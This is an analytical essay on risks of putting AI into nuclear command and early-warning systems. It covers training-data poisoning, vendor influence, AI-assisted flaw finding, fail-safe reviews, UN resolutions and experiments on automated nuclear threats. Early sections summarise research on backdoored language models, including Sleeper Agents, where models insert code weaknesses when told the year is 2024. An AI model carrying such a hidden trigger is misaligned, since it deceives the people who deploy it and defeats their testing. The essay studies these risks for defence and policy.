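Replacing an old program with an AI model would add a different kind of complexity. Developers collect training data, often from the public internet, and use it to set the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The vendor then delivers the model and may update it for years. An attacker could plant material in the training data (data poisoning), alter the weights, tamper with an update or recruit one of the vendor's employees.

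In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) tested how much poisoned material an attacker would need. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents trained the model to produce gibberish when its input contained a certain phrase and to behave normally otherwise. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

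The result matters because it suggests that larger models may be no harder to poison than smaller ones. One might have expected an attacker to need a fixed share of the data, and therefore more poisoned documents for a larger model. But gibberish is a crude effect, and the experiment did not show that so few documents could teach a large model something subtle, such as ignoring one type of missile. A warning model would also learn mainly from sensor records and simulated attacks rather than from web pages, so an attacker would probably need access to the contractor that prepares those data.

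Detecting the poison afterwards is harder. An engineer who reads an ordinary program may find malicious code, such as a line that triggers an unwanted action on a certain date or signal. Even this search can fail, because the tools that turn source code into a working program may themselves add a flaw. The security engineer Ross Anderson, whom Futter quotes, concluded that "you can't trust a system you didn't build yourself". An AI model has no such line to find, because the same weights produce both its normal answers and its response to the trigger, and researchers understand only part of how those weights work.

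Testing is also limited, because a clean test record cannot prove that no trigger exists. If the trigger is a string of 12 random letters, there are about 95 million billion possibilities, and trying them all at a million per second would take around 3,000 years. A tester might still find the trigger by chance or provoke the behaviour in another way.

Training a model to behave well does not reliably remove a planted flaw. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted weaknesses when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and training on examples that provoked it could even teach the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. Researchers have made some progress on detection. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al., 2024) reports a way to tell almost perfectly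 from the models' internal activity when they were about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted the flaw themselves, so they knew what to look for.

A false claim of sabotage would be harder to disprove for an AI model than for conventional software, because no inspection could show that the model was clean. A victim that learned of a real flaw might also be unable to repair it, and Gartzke and Lindsay expect coercion or pressure to use weapons in that situation. Switching the model off would help only if officers could still do the work without it. The damage would also depend on the model's place in the network. Schneider argues that highly centralised information-processing nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, and that attacks on trust in data carry the greatest escalation risk. A single model that interpreted sensor data for every command post would be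 such a node, and a flaw in it could undermine trust in the data.

### The vendor as a security risk

A vendor can influence a model without an outside attacker, and the US government has treated this as a security risk. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a supply-chain risk after a dispute about terms of use. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

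The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But a federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

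The case arose from an open disagreement rather than secret tampering, and it was not about NC3. But the government's concern would apply to any vendor that can change a model after delivery, even one with good intentions. Anthropic's side of the case suggests a different danger, which is that if a government can punish a vendor for insisting on limits, other vendors may be less willing to say what their models should not do. A nuclear command would need that advice from its vendors.

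### Does an attack still need a state?

Unal judged in *Cyber Armageddon* (2018) that a cyberattack on nuclear weapons systems would require "extraordinary state-level capabilities", because the attacker would have to exploit a range of weaknesses to gain physical or virtual access to closed networks. AI has since made one part of this work, finding weaknesses, much cheaper. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures designed to resist forgery by quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

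Researchers have also used AI to find flaws in software already in use. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) that researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models.

HAWK's design and PHP's code were public, so the models could analyse them. An attacker targeting a nuclear command system usually has neither its code nor a copy of the equipment to practise on. Lindsay (2019) wrote that the difficulty of gaining remote access to NC3 and covert control over it "cannot be overstated". An attacker using AI must still get malicious code into an isolated system, keep it hidden and make it work at the right moment.

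Finding flaws seems to have taken only a small part of Stuxnet's budget. Futter reports that Stuxnet relied on five previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Gartzke and Lindsay put the price of such vulnerabilities at hundreds of thousands of dollars each. At $500,000 each, the five would have cost $2.5 million, little more than 1% of even a $200 million programme. The rest would have gone on other work, such as studying the plant, writing the code and testing it. AI can now help with some of that work too, especially the programming, so the total cost of such an attack has probably fallen by more than cheaper vulnerabilities alone would save.

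Unal's judgement therefore still looks right for a direct attack on a closed nuclear system, although more states may now be capable of one. The judgement is less certain for attacks on the companies that supply those systems, because they use commercial software and connect to the internet. These suppliers can also use AI to search their own code for flaws, and unlike most attackers they have the complete source code.

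## Remedies: which safeguards against hacking also work for AI

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer argued that digital systems may already contain an intruder's code, that technical protection alone cannot give leaders enough confidence in those systems, and that an error could be catastrophic. They concluded that governments should change nuclear policy as well as computer security, revising their procedures and the way they deploy their forces so that a compromised system is less likely to cause a launch.

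They suspected existing systems because upgrades bring new digital components into old weapons, much of the manufacturing takes place outside secure factories, and nuclear forces depend on civilian services such as the electricity grid. An employee could also introduce malware by accident. They relied on the Defense Science Board's 2013 finding that no technical approach could "comprehensively" protect the Pentagon against a determined adversary. Even so, in 2017 the board recommended a "thin line" of key nuclear and conventional strike systems that could withstand cyberattacks.

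In the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Trump administration called NC3 "assured and effective" but conceded that cyber weapons had created "new challenges and potential vulnerabilities". It said it was working on network defence, authentication and data integrity. NTI replied that such an assessment holds only for one point in time. That is true of every security assessment and would not by itself justify a new nuclear policy. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer's better argument is that leaders with minutes to decide cannot rule out an intrusion, so even a small chance of one matters if their procedures leave no room for a mistake.

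### The same argument applied to AI

An AI system can be unreliable from its first day of use, even if nobody hacks it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes an early Soviet example, a computer program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. The resulting bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. Even perfect cybersecurity would not have removed this bias, because it would have protected the data from tampering without changing which data the officials selected.

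Technical assurance is also harder for AI, because no inspection can show that a model is free of hidden flaws. But a military can use AI to look for weaknesses in its own command systems, which slightly strengthens the case for technical protection.

The harm from an error depends on the AI's task. An error in a tool used to organise missile maintenance data might cause delay and expense, but an error in one used to inform the president whether missiles are coming could cause a war. NTI's conclusion therefore applies mainly to AI used to warn or advise leaders.

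Governments can also leave a particular AI model out of a command system, whereas a modern system can hardly work without digital components. A state can therefore consider whether it needs the model before it changes its nuclear posture to allow for the model's mistakes.

### More time to decide

Of the safeguards against hacking, longer decision time applies best to AI, because extra minutes help leaders whatever caused the false warning. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer thought it might be the only way to compensate for the cyber threat. They asked the military to develop options for giving leaders more time while preserving the ability to retaliate, possibly including a lower state of alert. But a state that waits may lose its silo-based missiles if the attack is real. It can risk waiting only if enough of its other weapons and communications would survive, and NTI recommended strengthening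 those too.

AI could lengthen or shorten the time available for a decision. Agahi hopes that faster analysis will help leaders verify a warning. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports concern at the 2026 Nuclear Ban Forum that AI in defence systems could instead leave decision-makers less time to defuse a crisis. Both could be right, because faster software gives the president more time only if commanders do not use the saved minutes for something else and the adversary does not speed up as well. A government that wants AI to give leaders more time would need procedures that reserve the saved minutes for the decision.

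NTI's study group also debated "decide under attack", a way to gain hours before a launch. On learning of an incoming attack, the president would immediately order a response, but the forces would carry it out only after a set period, such as ten hours. They might also have to wait for another condition, such as confirmation that a nuclear attack had happened and who was responsible. Supporters argued that the president could cancel the order if the warning proved false, while the adversary would still expect retaliation.

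Opponents feared that a president would give a delayed order too readily, that it might be hard to cancel, and that a leak could provoke another country to attack. Some were also uncomfortable with taking humans out of the loop. If the president were incapacitated during the delay, the order could go ahead without anyone having matched the response to the actual attack, and its legal basis would be uncertain. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer left the question for further study.

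The objection about humans matters for AI because, under such an order, the president makes the first decision but whoever confirms the attack determines whether the launch goes ahead. If an AI system did the confirming, the government could still truthfully say that a human had ordered the launch. Requiring an authorised person to approve the order again at the end of the delay would solve this problem, but retaliation would then depend on such a person surviving.

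### Back-ups, experts and hotlines

NTI recommended using more varied components and suppliers, reducing complexity and continuing to rely on some non-digital systems, so that one failure could not compromise several systems. This matters at least as much for AI, because one model may interpret the data from every sensor, and a second model may make the same mistakes. A display of the original radar and satellite readings that works without any model is a more dependable back-up than a second model. Officers would need to practise with it regularly, because a crew that has read AI summaries for five years may be slow to interpret the raw data.

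Unal and Lewis recommended layers of security instead of relying on air gaps. These safeguards work only partly for AI, because they make a model harder to tamper with but do not correct one that misreads genuine data.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) also wanted the government to keep a group of experts who understand both cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, some of them available at short notice. The equivalent experts for AI may be harder to find. According to NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), the people who build frontier models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. After a hack, specialists may be able to restore a clean copy of the software, but a model that was faulty from the start has no clean copy, so experts could do the most good before anyone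 installs it.

Hotlines need no adaptation for AI, because calling the supposed attacker is a useful check on a warning whether it came from a hacker, a broken chip or a model. A denial alone proves little, since a real attacker would also deny it. NTI's proposal for military cooperation on early warning may therefore be more valuable. NTI wanted talks with Russia first but also gave priority to China. Political conditions have since worsened. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in 2026 (Daryl Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, speech, Arms Control Association, 2026).

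### Restraining an adversary and restraining oneself

Futter and NTI both called for a norm against cyberattacks on nuclear systems. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer admitted that the norm would be hard to verify, and hard to apply where one satellite or network serves both nuclear and conventional forces. As an alternative, they suggested that countries separate nuclear systems from conventional ones and threaten serious consequences for any attack on the nuclear systems. They also expected that if states had agreed to the norm, the victim of an attack could more readily assume that a non-state group was responsible, which might prevent escalation. But that assumption would also give cover to a state that broke the norm.

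War games suggest that the temptation to break it would be strong. In games run by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, many players who could exploit a weakness in an opponent's NC3 did so. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

A norm against hacking protects a state only if its adversaries obey it. A limit on AI in nuclear command restrains the state's own designers, so a state can adopt one without a treaty. Keeping an unreliable model out of its warning system makes it safer even if no other state does the same. But the limit is hard to adopt if the state's leaders believe that AI would make warnings faster or more accurate, because they have to give up that advantage while suspecting that their rival has not.

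Limits on cyberattacks and limits on AI are both hard to verify, but limits on AI are probably harder. The victim of a cyberattack has some chance of discovering it. To check a limit on AI, foreign inspectors would need access to some of a country's most secret computers, and the country's engineers could still install a model after the inspectors left.

### Laws, pledges and votes

Congress acted on cybersecurity before any of the three studies appeared. Section 1651 of the defence authorisation act for 2018, which became law on 12 December 2017, required the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to jointly assess the cyber resilience of nuclear command and control every year. Section 1640 called for a plan for a wider programme to protect nuclear and other strategic systems. In the act for 2022, Congress required an independent review, known as a fail-safe review, of the safety,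 security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy does not bar the use of AI in warning or planning.

Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping made a similar pledge in November 2024, and France and Britain have one of their own. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, quotes both pledges and adds a demand that goes further.

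| Who | What should remain under human control |
|---|---|
| China and the United States, 16 November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| France and the United Kingdom | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" |
| UN General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" |

A president who ordered a launch because of an AI system's false warning would still have kept the American and Chinese pledge. The French and British wording is stronger because it also covers the information behind the decision. The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

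The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Japan, citing the balance between AI's opportunities and risks, had abstained when the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, according to Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

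The United States, France and Britain had already promised human control, so these votes do not necessarily show opposition to it. The three countries may have disliked the resolution's wider scope or its insistence on eliminating nuclear weapons. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) shows that the United States was explaining its vote on a separate, broader resolution about military AI when it warned of "centralized control over a critical technology".

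UN General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly put AI in nuclear command and control on the provisional agenda of the session that opened in September 2026. AI also came up in the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) discusses. In early December 2026, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons ended their review conference with a call for human control of those weapons, but the nuclear powers did not attend (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026).

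### Fail-safe reviews for AI

A pledge about the launch decision does not cover many other military uses of AI. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help to interpret vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association. That statement does not show how much nuclear operations rely on AI, since a command can use it heavily for general analysis without using it for warnings or launch orders.

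Isabelle Williams argued in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's September article that debates about human control are important but insufficient. AI that supports intelligence analysis, targeting or cyber operations can influence how leaders interpret a warning and what options they consider. She thought it unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI speeds up events so much that leaders need it to keep up. People also tend to trust machines too readily, which adds to the problem.

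Williams therefore called for new fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed country. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how accidents, mistakes or unauthorised acts could lead to nuclear use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can test a technology adequately. She argued that AI may invalidate all three assumptions, so reviewers would also have to establish where AI is used and what depends on it.

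A national review is more practical than a verified treaty because national reviewers can get access that no foreign inspector would have. But its findings would probably stay secret and do little to reassure a rival. A vendor might also update a model several times between reviews, a problem Congress could reduce by extending the annual assessment of cyber resilience to AI.

The Arms Control Association's November article calls for international agreements on operational safeguards, which would have to be specific enough to test. States could agree, for example, that officers always see the original sensor data beside an AI assessment, that no AI output reaches a launch system without a person's approval, and that crews regularly practise with the AI switched off. Each country's own reviewers could check these rules, and governments could exchange descriptions of them without revealing their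 software.

### The case for automating a threat

Such agreements would do little if a government saw an advantage in giving up human control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that automation could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat against another nuclear-armed state is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. They compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader might achieve the same effect by handing the launch decision to a computer that would carry out the threat regardless of the consequences.

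Their evidence comes from three survey experiments in Britain between 2023 and 2024. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had given NATO a vague warning not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read versions in which Russia explicitly threatened a nuclear strike, which either President Putin would order or an AI system would launch automatically. The table shows what changed when the explicit threat was automated.

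| Effect of automation | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian nuclear use seems more likely if NATO ignores the threat | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No significant difference |
| Less support for defying the threat | Yes | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
| Accidental nuclear use seems more likely | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No significant difference |

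The 2026 article summarises these results as showing that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. For the members of parliament, only the second finding holds when automated threats are compared with explicit threats under human control. They put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1% after the automated threat, 38.5% after the explicit threat under human control and 34.3% after the vague warning. Nearly all the extra credibility therefore came from making the threat explicit, which requires no AI. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain about the automated system, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters, but the experiments did not test either explanation.

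The scenario also removed a major practical obstacle by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. A real adversary would struggle to prove this, for the same reason that limits on AI are hard to verify, and might have kept a secret way to turn the system off. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that such uncertainty could weaken the threat.

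A government that really gave up control would also risk launching because of a false alarm. With the invented figures used earlier for two sensors that share a fault, a system that fired whenever both sensors raised an alarm would launch by mistake about once in 27 years. Over a 30-day crisis the risk would be about 0.3%, which a reckless leader might accept. But the system in the experiment would have to react to missiles and strike aircraft in a war zone, where misleading signals would probably be much more common.

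Schwartz and Horowitz suggest international agreements to limit AI in NC3, and do not recommend automated launch systems. They list China, France, Britain and the United States as having already made such commitments. The list does not include Russia, which makes the threat in their scenario.
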